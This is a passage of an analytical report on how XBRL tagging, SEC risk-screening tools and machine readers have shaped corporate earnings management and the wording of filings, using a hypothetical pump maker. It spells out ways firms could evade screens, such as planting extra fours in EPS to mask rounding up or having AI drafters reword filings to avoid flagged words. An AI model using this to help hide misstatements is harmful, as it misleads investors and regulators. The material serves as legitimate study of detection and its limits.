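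Mistakes also make companies hard to compare. If Harrow enters its revenue as 412 instead of 412,000,000, a program will take it for a tiny business. Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim (2018) noted in *Leveling the Playing Field between Large and Small Institutions* that companies had little guidance on custom tags at first and that early filings contained redundant tags and errors. During roughly their first two years, the SEC protected companies from liability for tagging mistakes if they had tried in good faith to tag correctly and fixed the mistakes promptly. That was reasonable for a new system, but careless tagging therefore had few consequences for companies. An error like Harrow's is easy to spot, but an unnecessary custom tag looks like a legitimate choice.

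### Whether manipulation moved elsewhere

A company that finds it too risky to manipulate accruals can raise its profit by changing its operations instead. Suppose software now compares Harrow's bad-debt estimate with those of other pump makers, so Harrow leaves the estimate at 3 percent and cancels $800,000 of research. Its profit rises by as much as it would have if Harrow had cut the estimate, and every number in the filing is correct. But Harrow may have one fewer new pump to sell in a few years. Researchers call this real earnings management. It is often legal, and an auditor has little reason to object. If tagging only pushed companies from one method to the other, investors could end up worse off.

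Hsieh and colleagues looked for such a shift by studying how companies produced their tags. Some companies finished their report before converting it to XBRL. Others used "disclosure management" software, which attaches the tags to the underlying accounting data, so the report and the tags come from the same source. Hsieh and colleagues used a 2013 survey of 442 US companies to identify which ones used this software and when they had started, then matched the answers with financial data for 2007 to 2014.

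Companies that used the integrated software had lower absolute discretionary accruals. If the software had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time (p = 0.022). The data look rough, though. Absolute discretionary accruals had a mean of 0.86 and a median of 0.10, so a few extreme values pulled up the mean. The sample is also 1,000 company-years in the text but 757 in the tables.

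The evidence of a shift to real earnings management is weaker. Hsieh and colleagues used three signs of it:

| Sign | How it can raise profit | Change with integrated software |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually low operating cash flow | Discounts and easy credit bring sales forward | Significant (p = 0.040) |
| Unusually high production costs | Making more units spreads fixed costs more thinly | Not significant |
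| Unusually low discretionary spending | Cuts to items such as research and advertising reduce costs | Not significant |

Even the cash flow result is doubtful. Abnormal cash flow is actual operating cash flow minus the amount expected from the company's sales, and low values suggest manipulation. Before any adjustments, the average rose from 0.14 to 0.21 after companies adopted the software. The result points towards manipulation only after a regression adjusts for other differences between companies, including operating cash flow. Holding actual cash flow constant leaves mainly the expected amount to vary, so the result may reflect differences in sales rather than discounts. Companies also chose their own software, and larger and more profitable ones were more likely to have the integrated kind.

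The Italian study by Szívós and Poszavecz is more recent, but its evidence is no stronger. It covers 223 non-financial companies between 2016 and 2022. Tagging became compulsory for listed companies in Italy in 2021, and they concluded that real earnings management then rose as accrual-based management fell. Their index of real earnings management, which was 0.056 higher under compulsory tagging, adds abnormal cash flow and abnormal discretionary spending and subtracts abnormal production costs. By Hsieh and colleagues' definitions, however, a company that manipulates its operations has low cash flow, high production costs and low discretionary spending, all of which lower the index. Under those definitions, the rise in the index suggests less real earnings management.

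The apparent trade-off between the two methods in Italy could also come from how they are measured. Higher operating cash flow raises the index and reduces accruals, so the two tend to move in opposite directions even if nobody is managing earnings. The study also has no untagged group for comparison, because all the companies had to start tagging at the same time. Many businesses were also recovering from the first shock of the pandemic in 2021.

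Results from other countries conflict. Szívós and Poszavecz cite studies from China and Indonesia that found a move from accruals to real earnings management. But *The Effect of eXtensible Business Reporting Language (XBRL) Adoption on Earnings Management* (Frista, Utama and Siregar, 2023) found that both kinds increased in Indonesia, based on 2,560 company-years of data from 2012 to 2019. The increase in real earnings management was smaller at companies audited by one of the four largest accounting firms, so the effect of tagging may depend on who audits the company.

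A longer US study also casts doubt on a simple shift. Espahbodi, Espahbodi and Kose (2021), in *Earnings management in the short and long term post regulation periods*, studied 1996 to 2018 and found that accrual-based management fell soon after new regulations but later returned to its earlier level. Real earnings management also fell, which they noted was contrary to earlier research. They studied financial regulation in general, so the results can't isolate XBRL's effect, but do show that a fall in the first few quarters after a new rule may not last.

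Managers can also move a cost to a different line of the income statement. Suppose Harrow records $2 million of ordinary factory wages as "restructuring costs". Its final profit doesn't change, but investors who ignore one-off costs will think the pump business earned $2 million more than it did. Accruals and cash flow don't change either, so the Jones model can't detect the move. Software that compares tags with line labels will find the standard tag for restructuring costs on a line labeled "restructuring costs" and report no mismatch.

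Sanad (2023), in *Does XBRL adoption eliminate misclassification of income statement items?*, found more of this misclassification after XBRL reporting began in the United Arab Emirates. The study covered non-financial companies on the Dubai and Abu Dhabi stock exchanges from 2012 to 2019. Tagging may make misclassification more rewarding, because a program that collects operating profit from thousands of filings uses each company's categories without checking them. One study of a small market isn't enough to establish that. Still, misclassification is more directly relevant to machine reading than cuts to research are, because it changes the label that the software relies on.

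### More numbers in the footnotes

Companies changed how they managed profit, and they also published more. The SEC had intended them to disclose the same information as before in a new format. To see whether they did, Blankespoor's *The Impact of Investor Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (2012) used a purpose-written program to count the numbers in the footnotes of 13,969 annual reports.

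When the largest companies had to start tagging every number in their footnotes, they added an average of 135 numbers, or about 7 percent. This was significantly larger than any change at companies that did not yet have to tag every number. Blankespoor argues that detail brings a company little benefit if it is too hard for investors to process. Once processing is easier, investors are more likely to use the detail and to notice when it is missing. The increase was about 160 numbers at companies whose results are hard to sum up in one figure, such as those in several industries, and about 80 at simpler ones. It was smaller where more analysts and large investors already followed the company.

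The size difference between the groups is a problem here too. Companies in the tagging group averaged $18.9 billion of publicly held shares, against $1 billion in the comparison group, and the result was weaker among companies of more similar size. The published version, *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (Blankespoor, 2019), compared tagging companies with matched companies that had not adopted detailed tagging, used two further methods, and again found an increase. The types of footnote that grew suggest that companies were responding to regulators as well as to investors and other readers.

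This fits the model by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in which companies publish less if an AI reader makes up missing forecasts but may publish more if it detects that they are missing. A program that reads tags doesn't make anything up, so omissions stay visible.

More numbers don't make a filing more truthful, though, and Blankespoor acknowledged that they can add noise. They can also make a filing harder for people to read. The footnotes of the largest companies already contained more than 1,800 numbers on average. Easier processing helped investors who already had the software and skill. Hsieh and colleagues' review cites research by Blankespoor and others that found the information gap between large and small investors grew in the first years of tagging, because small investors needed time to learn to use the data.

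### From comparing numbers to judging them

XBRL made it easy to find out that Harrow expected to lose 1 percent of what its customers owed while other pump makers expected to lose 3 percent, but the tagged data didn't show whether 1 percent was right. Somebody still had to notice the gap, work out whether Harrow had more reliable customers, and decide whether to ask the company about it. The SEC has used accrual models to automate part of that work.

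An AI reviewer can read the footnote about Harrow's customers, look up how much they failed to pay in earlier years and flag the 1 percent estimate as possibly too low. It can also read the MD&A, which the 2009 rule left untagged, and may classify "pump refurbishment income" as service revenue even under a custom tag. If easier comparison reduced manipulation of accruals, a reviewer that can also check the estimates could reduce it more.

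But AI review doesn't prevent every other form of earnings management. It can detect that Harrow cut its research budget, but the filing alone won't show whether the project was bad or the managers needed the profit. Misclassification could become easier to disguise if an AI drafter writes a convincing explanation of a restructuring that matches the label and the tag. To find the misclassified wages, the reviewer would need the payroll records, which investors and their software don't have.

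The XBRL studies also provide little evidence about companies that repeatedly revise their figures until a checker accepts them. An XBRL tag doesn't pass or fail a bad-debt estimate, so Harrow could not use tagging to find an estimate that would pass, as it could with an AI reviewer.

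## How the SEC's screening software works and how companies respond

The SEC receives more than 4,500 filings of all kinds a day, according to a presentation by Gerig on the agency's data, so its staff need a way to decide what to look at first. Since the financial crisis, its economists have built several tools for this. Officials' speeches show what kinds of company the tools pick out, but don't give enough detail for Harrow to work out its own score.

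### From an accrual model to a dashboard

One of the earliest tools was the Accounting Quality Model. Lewis (2012) described it in *Risk Modeling at the SEC* when he was the agency's chief economist and his staff were still developing it. Like the modified Jones model, it starts from a company's accruals, but it is also meant to explain the discretionary part using two groups of factors.

"Risk indicators" tend to accompany earnings management. Lewis's examples included reporting high profits to investors while choosing tax treatments that keep taxable income low, keeping many transactions off the balance sheet, changing auditors and publishing results late. "Risk inducers", such as a loss of market share, give managers a motive to manage earnings. Harrow already has an inducer, because its biggest customer has left for a competitor. If it also replaced its auditor and filed late, the model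 would probably rank it as riskier.

The software ranks companies against others in their industry. Lewis expected SEC staff to use the ranking when reviewing filings, preparing examinations, focusing investigations and judging whether a tip was plausible. He said the software could not detect fraud, because aggressive but legal accounting can produce the same signal. He also withheld the full list of factors and their weights, saying he couldn't "give away the store".

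An AI drafter could do little about most of the factors that Lewis did disclose. Rewording the MD&A doesn't change whether the company lost a customer or switched auditors. A company could still escape detection by the accrual part of the model through real earnings management, but that requires changing its business decisions.

The model grew into the Corporate Issuer Risk Assessment program, or CIRA. Bauguess, then the SEC's deputy chief economist, said in the speech *Has Big Data Made Us Lazy?* that by 2016 CIRA gave staff more than 230 measures of each company, including earnings smoothing, auditor activity and tax treatment. Staff see the measures on dashboards. Ceresney (2016) said in *Directors Forum 2016 Keynote Address* that his enforcement staff used them to compare a company with its peers and to list all the companies that met chosen criteria. Staff could also change the cut-offs,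 so a company that worked out one year's threshold could not rely on it the next.

### Software that reads the prose

The SEC's first experiments with text were simple word counts. After the financial crisis, staff wanted to know whether they could have used filings to foresee the problems with credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. *The Role of Big Data, Machine Learning, and AI in Assessing Risks* (Bauguess, 2017) reports that three banks first mentioned the contracts in 1998 and more than 100 companies had done so by 2004. Mentions rose sharply only in 2009, when the crisis was well under way. An earlier increase would have helped only if someone had known to search for those words.

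Topic modelling removes that requirement. The software finds groups of words that tend to appear together and estimates how much of each document each group takes up. If about a fifth of other pump makers' MD&A is about sales and margins, but only a twentieth of Harrow's is, Harrow stands out even though nobody programmed the software to look for sales. A separate tone analysis counts words that are negative in a financial context. A second algorithm then learns which topics and tones accompanied past bad examination results or enforcement cases, and assigns a risk level to each new filing.

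One such system covers filings by investment advisers. Bauguess reported that in tests on past data, it was five times better than random at finding language that could merit a referral to enforcement. Examiners use the results to decide which advisers to visit first, but many of the warnings turn out to have innocent explanations, and examiners can't tell from a high score what the adviser may have done wrong. Bauguess did not give a comparable test result for company annual reports.

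A system trained this way can learn only from misconduct that somebody found. Suppose thousands of companies have blamed a bad year on "changes in customer demand" and the SEC never questioned them. Some of those explanations may have hidden misconduct, but they all appear in the training data as harmless, so the software learns to treat the phrase as safe. An AI drafter trained on the same published filings is likely to write the same kind of sentence.

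### The plans for AI

On 4 March 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, set out what the agency wants from newer AI. Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*, listed five uses:

- assessing risks to help choose whom to examine
- detecting possible fraud and rule violations
- reviewing disclosures faster
- responding to public comments on proposed rules
- evaluating risks to the whole market

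Using AI to review disclosures would affect Harrow most directly, because AI would then help staff read its filing as well as decide whether to read it. Atkins did not say which models the SEC would use for this, what they would look for or how often they make mistakes.

Atkins said that people must take part at every stage of risk assessment, and that an algorithm's finding can't be the only basis for an enforcement action. Bauguess said almost the same in 2017, when the software was far weaker. Atkins argued that algorithms can't weigh credibility or assess intent for the foreseeable future, though that may change as models improve. But he also appealed to due process, and a company's right to have a person judge its case doesn't depend on how good the software is.

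The SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026) describes three tools that the agency built in-house to help staff work with tagged data. Filer Profile combines a company's financial and audit data and highlights possible risks. The Financial Statement Query Viewer compares companies and tracks changes in their footnotes, so it would show if Harrow had reworded its note on bad debts. iView can pick out custom tags such as `harrow:PumpRefurbishmentIncome`. Enforcement staff also analysed machine-readable data in an investigation of cybersecurity disclosures that led to charges against four companies in October 2024.

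SEC staff had access to several large language models by September 2025, according to *OMB Memorandum M-25-21 Compliance Plan* (Szczepanik, 2025). Much of the SEC's AI software is commercial, so the agency may not be able to inspect the code or the model. The SEC publishes an inventory of its AI uses, but its divisions can propose leaving some out. Those uses may well include the ones a company would most like to know about.

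Some of the selection process may not be written down. The SEC Office of Inspector General (2025) found that staff had kept inconsistent records of how they chose annual reports for reviews beyond the required ones. Their internal guidance had been in draft since May 2017 and did not address five of the six risk factors that the SEC must consider. Companies can't easily game an unwritten rule, but it is also hard for anyone to check whether the rule works well.

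### Why flags go to people

Misstatements are rare, so even a good screening tool is wrong about most of the companies it flags. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5,000 companies file annual reports and 100 of them misstate their accounts. The software flags 70 of those 100, but it also wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 4,900, or 490 companies. Staff receive 560 flags, of which only 70 (12.5 percent) are correct.

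That is much better than choosing companies at random, which would be right 2 percent of the time. But if the SEC brought cases based on flags alone, it would accuse seven honest companies for every one that had misstated its accounts. A person can often clear a company quickly. Harrow's accruals, for example, look suspicious until someone reads about the warehouse in Note 14.

The same software is more useful when staff have other evidence. Suppose the SEC has tips about 100 companies, 20 of which have misstated their accounts. The software would flag 14 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80, so 14 of its 22 flags, or 64 percent, would be right. Bauguess said in 2016 that investigators could use the risk models to look for instant corroboration of a tip.

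These error rates assume that companies don't adapt. Now suppose the flags depend on wording, and that companies with AI drafters can halve their chance of getting one:

| Who adapts | Misstating companies flagged | Honest companies flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 | 490 | 12.5% |
| Only misstating companies | 35 | 490 | 6.7% |
| All companies | 35 | 245 | 12.5% |

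If only the misstating companies adapt, staff may notice that they are finding fewer misstatements. If every company adapts, the software misses 65 misstatements instead of 30, but it seems to be working well because staff have half as many flags to check and the flags are as reliable as before. The SEC could discover the increase only by examining companies that the software did not flag. Its rule of reviewing every company at least once every three years helps, provided the reviews are thorough enough to find what the software missed.

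### The missing fours

Academics have published one screening test that anyone can run. It uses earnings per share (EPS), a company's profit divided by its number of shares. US companies report EPS to the nearest cent.

Suppose a company with 100 million shares earns $13.44 million in a quarter. Its earnings per share (EPS) are 13.44 cents, which it reports as 13 cents. If its managers find another $60,000 of profit, EPS rises to 13.50 cents and they can report 14. That increases profit by less than half a percent but reported EPS by almost 8 percent, perhaps enough to meet analysts' forecasts. Starting from 13.14 cents, they would need $360,000 to report the same extra cent, which is harder to find and to justify to an auditor. Managers are therefore most tempted when the tenths digit of EPS, measured in cents, is a 4.

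If nobody manages earnings, that digit should be a 4 about one time in ten, or in roughly 100 of 1,000 quarterly reports. If managers raise 30 of those to the next half cent, 70 fours remain and there are about 130 fives. The evidence is the shortage of fours across many reports, because in any single report a $60,000 change to a bad-debt estimate may be defensible.

Grundfest and Malenko (2009), in *Quadrophobia*, found such a shortage and named it after the fear of the number four. Companies report earnings per share only in whole cents, so the researchers had to recalculate the unrounded figures (Advisor Perspectives, *Quadrophobia*, 2010). Their first sample covered 22,460 companies from 1980 to 2006, according to The Stanford Daily. The shortage grew when a company gained analyst coverage and shrank when it lost coverage, which suggests that managers were rounding up to please the market.

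*Quadrophobia* (Malenko, Grundfest and Shen, 2022) uses a company's history of missing fours to measure how aggressive its reporting is. The measure predicted later restatements, SEC enforcement actions and shareholder class actions. The pattern of missing fours was stronger at companies that tied executives' pay more closely to the share price, and at those that expected to break the terms of their loans. The online appendix discusses accruals, real earnings management and misclassification as three ways to round up. It cites an earlier argument that managers have little time between calculating the unrounded figure and announcing it, so they are unlikely to use accruals outside working capital. Working-capital accruals include estimates of what customers will fail to pay, which managers can change quickly.

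Grundfest and Malenko acknowledged that the rounding itself may result from proper accounting. The test is also weak evidence against any one company. If each digit is equally likely, an honest company has about a 1.5 percent chance of reporting no fours in ten years of quarterly results. Among 5,000 honest companies, about 74 would do so by chance.

### The SEC's earnings-per-share cases

Investigators were reportedly looking into quadrophobia by July 2018, judging by the title of a client note from the law firm Davis Polk, *Quarterly EPS Guidance Targeted, and Quadrophobia Allegedly Investigated* (2018). In September 2020 the SEC (2020) announced the first two cases from its EPS Initiative, which uses data analysis to look for signs of earnings management. Both companies settled without admitting or denying the findings.

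Interface, a carpet maker, made manual accounting adjustments without proper support in several quarters of 2015 and 2016, including to the amounts it set aside for managers' bonuses. It often did so when its own forecasts showed it would miss analysts' estimates. The company paid $5 million, its former finance chief paid $70,000, and its former chief accounting officer paid $45,000.

In two quarters when the bank Fulton Financial was already on track to meet or beat forecasts, it recorded a reduction in the value of its rights to service mortgages. The reduction did not fit the valuation method described in the same filings. In mid-2017 the bank reversed it, which added a penny to EPS in a quarter when it would otherwise have fallen short of forecasts. Fulton paid $1.5 million. A check for only slightly inflated profits would have missed the two earlier quarters, when the bank reported too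 little profit.

The SEC had charged a third company by September 2021 but had never formally announced the initiative, according to *Data Analytics Gives SEC Enforcement Edge On Earnings* (Kobre, 2021). Compliance Week's *All EPS Initiative articles* lists later cases, including one with the programme's highest penalty up to that point. At the time of the first orders, Mondaq (2020) observed that the SEC did not say which data points would attract its attention. The SEC may count missing fours, but the published facts of the first two cases are about meeting forecasts. Software could also have found those companies by looking for results that matched or just beat analysts' estimates quarter after quarter.

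### How a company could hide the pattern

A company that knew about the test might aim for 13.60 cents instead of 13.50, to avoid a suspicious number of fives. That would require another $100,000 of reported profit and would not replace the missing four. It would do better to add fours in other quarters. Suppose its true EPS in one of them is 13.38 cents. Adding $20,000 of profit makes that 13.40. The company reports 13 cents either way, so investors see no difference, but its record now contains a four. If it does this once for every four it removes, the count looks normal.

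An investigator could also look for missing threes, and the company could then spread its changes over more digits. An AI system with access to the accounts could calculate these adjustments in seconds. But unlike rewording the MD&A, making them means changing the books, so the company would be committing a second manipulation to hide the first. An auditor whose software checks every journal entry might notice a series of small, late adjustments with no business reason.

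Fours could become more common again after enforcement either because managers stopped rounding up or because they learned to hide it. If they stopped, more companies should miss forecasts by a penny, whereas if they are hiding it, companies should narrowly meet forecasts as often as before and other digits might become unusually rare. According to Woodruff Sawyer, an insurance broker, the later and larger sample covers 951,612 quarterly reports but ends in 2013. The first orders came seven years later, so the sample can't show whether companies changed their behaviour in response.

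### Deterrence or concealment

Ceresney said in 2016 that enforcement had been a significant deterrent. He also reported that restatements by public companies fell from 1,842 in 2006 to 761 in 2009, then stayed at about 800 to 850 a year. The fall came before the SEC had the Accounting Quality Model, and the number did not fall further afterward, so these figures don't show that the software deterred anyone. Restatements are also a poor measure of honesty, because companies restate their accounts only after someone has found a mistake, so the count misses misstatements that stay hidden.

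Enforcement figures are similarly hard to interpret. Ceresney said SEC actions over companies' reporting and disclosure rose from 53 in fiscal 2013 to 114 in fiscal 2015, but the agency had also moved staff back to this work after the financial crisis. More recently, companies' repayments of illegal gains, with interest, fell to $108 million in fiscal 2025, according to *Research Highlights* from the NYU Pollack Center for Law & Business. That was the lowest total in the center's records by more than $300 million. Breheny, Fox and colleagues report in *Matters To Consider for the 2026 Annual Meeting and Reporting Season* that the number of SEC comment letters also fell in the year to June 2025, after two years of increases. Companies may have been behaving better, or the SEC may have been checking and punishing less. In the second case, the deterrent would be weaker just as AI drafting makes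 it easier to avoid a flag.

Deterrence also depends on managers thinking they are doing something wrong. Strategic Finance's *The SEC's EPS Initiative* noted that some finance professionals consider earnings management acceptable. The SEC's order against Interface may convince them that unsupported entries are wrong, but they may still see a convenient estimate as good judgment.

The SEC wants companies to know the rules behind some of its checks. Companies can run published validation rules on their tagged data before filing, and one of these rules catches negative values for items that can't be negative. If Harrow uses it to find and fix a stray minus sign, investors get better data and SEC staff have one less error to follow up on. But the rule would accept a positive number that was completely wrong.

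The wording of a filing is harder to treat this way. Bauguess described a study by Hoberg and Lewis, the SEC's former chief economist, which found that companies charged over their financial reporting wrote less than others about their performance. He thought this was consistent with playing down real problems. The companies were probably hiding those problems from investors rather than from topic-modelling software, which was still new to the SEC. Now that the finding is public, a company in the same position could ask an AI drafter to add paragraphs about its performance. Its filing would then look normal to the software, even if the new paragraphs left out a problem such as the loss of a customer.

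## How the language of filings changed with machine readers and machine writers

Hedge funds and banks also run software over company filings and trade on what it finds. A company that cares about its share price may have more reason to write for these programs than for the SEC's. If companies do this, their wording should have changed as more programs began to read it, which researchers can check because the filings are public. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, AI has also written some of the text, and investors' trades give some idea of whether they learn more or less from it.

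### Counting machine readers

The main study of how companies write for software is *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, by Cao and colleagues. It relies on the logs of EDGAR, the SEC's online archive of filings. The logs the SEC published cover 2003 to mid-2017 and list each request for a document with the internet address it came from. The study treats an address as a machine on any day when it downloaded filings from more than 50 companies, since few people could read that many. It also counts known web crawlers as machines, and it looks only at downloads in the first week after each filing appeared.

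By this rule, machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, or from 39 to 78 percent of all downloads. *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the same figures. The rule probably misses many machines. The figures imply that all other downloads rose more than 80-fold, from about 560,000 to 47 million, and the number of human readers is unlikely to have grown that fast. A looser rule, which counts any address with more than 50 requests a day as a machine, attributes almost all recent downloads to machines. The 50-company rule can also mistake people for machines, for instance when dozens of analysts in one office share an internet address.

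Because a download doesn't show that anyone analysed the filing, Cao and colleagues traced the busiest addresses to investment firms. Half of the top ten were hedge funds that trade using computer models, led by Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma with more than 500,000 downloads each. But the top 20 firms together made only about 2.5 million downloads. If the counts are comparable, that is a tiny part of the 165 million in 2016 alone, and most of the machines in the data may belong to people who never traded on what they collected.

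Cao and colleagues predict how many machines will read a filing from the average number of machine downloads of the company's filings over the previous four quarters. Ranking companies by this number can give very different results from ranking them by the share of downloads made by machines. In 2016, they report, Georgia Power had among the fewest machine downloads but among the highest shares, presumably because hardly anyone else downloaded its filings. Apple and Alphabet had some of the lowest shares because so many people read their filings.

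Harrow could not have watched these downloads as they happened, because the SEC released the logs about six months late. Its investor relations staff would still have had some idea of who owned the shares and how those investors worked. The study's main results hold with download figures from a year earlier.

### Making filings easier to process

Companies with many machine readers made their filings easier for software to handle. Cao and colleagues scored each filing on five features:

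- how easily a program can separate the tables from the text
- how easily it can extract numbers from the text
- whether tables have clear headings, rows and cells
- whether the filing contains everything itself or sends the reader to other documents
- how many of its characters are standard ones

They put the five scores on a common scale and averaged them. A rise of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads, which are measured on a logarithmic scale, went with a rise of 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability. That is almost six times as many downloads, and enough of a rise in readability to move a filing from the middle of the ranking to about the 59th percentile. Downloads by everyone else had no clear relationship with the overall score, which suggests that companies were not just making their reports easier to process in response to general demand.

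It is harder to tell which causes which, because investors may also prefer to run software on filings that suit it. The study therefore used the share of working-age people with information technology degrees in each state, averaged over the states where a company's investors have their headquarters. Companies and investors could hardly have chosen this measure with filings in mind. Companies whose investors could more easily hire such people also had more machine-readable filings, though the association was half as strong, at 0.12 standard deviations.

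Most of this is honest adaptation. The link was strongest for keeping everything in one document and using standard characters, neither of which hides information. Machine readability rose most steeply before 2008, so companies were already adapting before the SEC required them to tag their numbers in XBRL.

The benefits were uneven, however. For each standard deviation increase in a filing's expected machine readership, the first profitable trade after its release came 13 to 22 seconds sooner. The gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell the shares also widened more. Dealers widen that gap when they fear the other side knows more than they do. Everyone gets access to Harrow's report at the same moment, but for the next few minutes investors with software know more about what it contains.

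### The 2011 list of negative words

Companies might make their news look better by changing the words in a filing, which they can't do by changing the layout of a table. For years, researchers measured a document's tone by counting words from the Harvard psychological dictionary, a general list not designed for finance. It classifies "liability" as negative, though every balance sheet has liabilities. In 2011, the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial documents. They found that almost three-quarters of the Harvard dictionary's negative words usually aren't negative in those documents. Investors soon began using the new list in their software.

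Cao and colleagues used this to test whether companies wrote for software. If they did, companies with many machine readers should have cut back on the newly listed words after 2011, while their use of the Harvard words should not have fallen in the same way. The study's difference-in-differences analysis compared how word use changed between filings up to 2010 and filings from 2012 onward at companies with more and fewer machine readers.

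The results fit the prediction. An average filing contained 1.63 listed negative words per 100. After 2011, a rise of one standard deviation in machine downloads was associated with a further drop of about 0.1 words per 100, or about 50 of the roughly 815 negative words in a 50,000-word report. Use of these words followed similar trends in the third of filings with the most machine downloads and the third with the fewest until 2011, then diverged.

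Use of the Harvard words didn't fall, and it rose slightly in the test comparing each company with its own earlier filings. The coefficients in the slides by Cao and colleagues imply that a 50,000-word report lost about 44 listed words and gained about 26 Harvard ones. This suggests that some managers replaced listed words with synonyms instead of just leaving out the bad news. There was no clear rise in the test comparing companies within the same industry, so the evidence for substitution is weaker than the evidence for the drop in listed words.

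As with XBRL, the obvious rival explanation is the recovery from the financial crisis. Across all companies, the words that became rarer after 2011 included "restructuring", "restatement", "declined" and "misstatement", which companies had less need to use. Restatements, for example, had already fallen sharply before the list came out. The Harvard comparison doesn't rule out this explanation, because a company whose finances really improved would use fewer financial words for bad news, but not necessarily fewer general ones.

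But an explanation based on the recovery would have to show why the two groups moved together through the crisis and separated only after the list came out. The results also held when Cao and colleagues took account of restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives. The list's release date is inexact, because Loughran and McDonald had put their paper online in 2009. But other researchers cited it only 10 times before 2011, and 243 times by 2013, so few companies are likely to have known about the list much before 2011. Part of the drop probably came from companies writing for software.

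The risk of lawsuits held some companies back, but those that needed to raise money cut the listed words more than others did and made their filings easier for software to process. The published version by Cao and colleagues reports the same pattern, which fits Hardt and colleagues' model. A general improvement in writing style wouldn't obviously depend on whether a company was about to sell bonds.

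After 2011, the tone measured by the list also predicted share returns less well. That could be because companies had learned to avoid the words, but predictions of share returns often stop working once researchers publish them, because traders act on them.

### Sentences and voices

Replacing words with synonyms should work less well against better software. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that can assess a whole sentence because it accounts for the order of words and how they affect each other. Cao and colleagues used a version trained on financial documents to measure the share of negative sentences in each company's MD&A. After BERT's release, that share fell more at companies whose investors had more capacity to use AI.

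The test covers only 2016, 2017 and 2019, so the "after" period is a single year. The version of BERT that scored the sentences dates from 2020, so no company in the sample could have tested its draft on that version, though companies could have used the original. The result adds a little to the evidence from the word list, but one unusual year could easily explain it.

Executives may also adapt how they speak. Some investors run software on recordings of earnings calls, where executives present quarterly results and answer analysts' questions. Cao and colleagues analysed 43,462 recordings from 3,290 companies between 2010 and 2016. Executives at companies with more machine downloads sounded slightly more excited and more positive, with positivity rising by 0.28 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in downloads. The analysis controlled for whether profits had beaten forecasts,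 so good results alone don't explain the difference.

There is no equivalent here of the 2011 list, and the downloads show only who collected the company's filings, not who ran software on its calls. The result may reflect a general trend toward media training at companies with sophisticated investors. Still, some executives do prepare for software. Luke Ellis, then head of the investment firm Man Group, was coached to avoid words that algorithms might pick up. Maurer reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise now uses an AI platform to analyse the tone and delivery of its executives' answers.

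### Gaming or better wording

Suppose that Harrow's reporting manager knows the 2011 list and has three ways to describe the year:

| Sentence | Listed negative words | What a person learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Sales declined 12 percent after our largest customer terminated its contract." | 2 | The size of the fall and its cause |
| "Sales were 12 percent lower after our largest customer ended its contract." | 0 | The same |
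| "Sales reflected changes in customer demand." | 0 | Almost nothing |

The second sentence fools a word counter but not a person, and the third fools both. A program that only counts words gives them the same score, and so does a study that measures tone by counting words. Cao and colleagues' data therefore show that companies adapted their wording, but can't show how often they also withheld something. The rise in Harvard words suggests that at least some companies wrote sentences like the second.

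Managers can also have good reasons to avoid the listed words. The slides by Cao and colleagues include the sentence "The concern about a possible delay is unwarranted." This is good news, but a word counter may mark it as bad. Rewriting it as "We expect to deliver on time" helps the software classify it correctly and spares human readers a double negative.

The case for calling it gaming is stronger for words that express doubt. Loughran and McDonald also listed words about uncertainty, such as "approximate", and weak modal words, such as "possibly" and "could". Companies with many machine readers also used fewer of these after 2011. If Harrow changes "we could lose up to $1.2 million of what customers owe us" to "we expect to lose $1.2 million", it replaces a range with a single figure and sounds more confident, though it is no more certain than before.

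Cao, Liang and Moon argue in *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions* that machine readers may reduce managers' discretion over financial statements, because software can verify a figure more easily than a choice of words. This fits the fall in accruals after companies adopted XBRL. It also suggests that a company under pressure from software would focus on the wording of its MD&A, where auditors check least.

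Word lists matter less now that investors can ask a language model why Harrow's sales fell. A model would interpret the first two sentences similarly and should detect that the third gives no real explanation. Companies would then need other methods, such as reordering paragraphs. The study's download data show that companies respond to a reader with a published rule, but the data end five years before ChatGPT, so they don't show how strongly companies respond to today's models.

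### How detectors find AI-written text

Measuring how much of a filing AI wrote is harder than counting downloads, because nobody logs it. Companies don't have to disclose whether AI helped write their financial reports, so researchers look for traces in the text.

The most reliable methods estimate the share of AI text in a large collection without deciding who wrote any particular document or sentence. Suppose the word "pivotal" appears in 1 percent of the sentences people write and 5 percent of the sentences AI writes. If it appears in 2 percent of the sentences in a large batch, AI probably wrote about a quarter of them, because three-quarters at 1 percent and one-quarter at 5 percent average out to 2 percent. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, applied a more elaborate version of this method to 537,413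 corporate press releases, among other texts.

The method was tested on mixtures of press releases from before ChatGPT and AI-written ones. For releases on PRNewswire, a distribution service, it estimated 2.9 percent AI text when there was none, 13.2 percent when the true share was 10 percent, and 27.3 percent when it was 25 percent. These estimates are about 2 to 3 points too high, so a reader can roughly correct them by subtracting that amount.

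There is no such correction for the opposite error, failing to detect AI text. The method can't reliably find AI text that a person has edited heavily, or text from a model that imitates people well. Press releases on another service, Newswire, reached 24.3 percent AI text in December 2023 and stayed near that level until September 2024. Companies may have stopped adopting AI, or the newer text may have become harder to detect. Because the method can miss AI text, Liang and colleagues suggest treating their estimates as a lower bound.

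AI-text detectors are much less reliable on a single filing than on a large collection. Pew Research Center, which studied AI text on web pages in 2026, notes that detectors sometimes mistake human writing for AI text, or AI text for human writing, but show clear patterns across many documents. Some detectors have also mistaken the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text, which would be unfair to foreign companies that file in the United States.

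Simple signs of AI writing are even less conclusive. *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it* (Liebergall, 2026) describes a search by Barron's for sentences like "it's not X, it's Y", which many people associate with AI. Barron's found them in 208 corporate documents from 2025, including one in which the bank Citizens Financial said its ship was "not just on the horizon". People wrote such sentences long before ChatGPT, so the count can suggest a trend but can't prove that AI wrote any particular letter.

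### How much text AI writes

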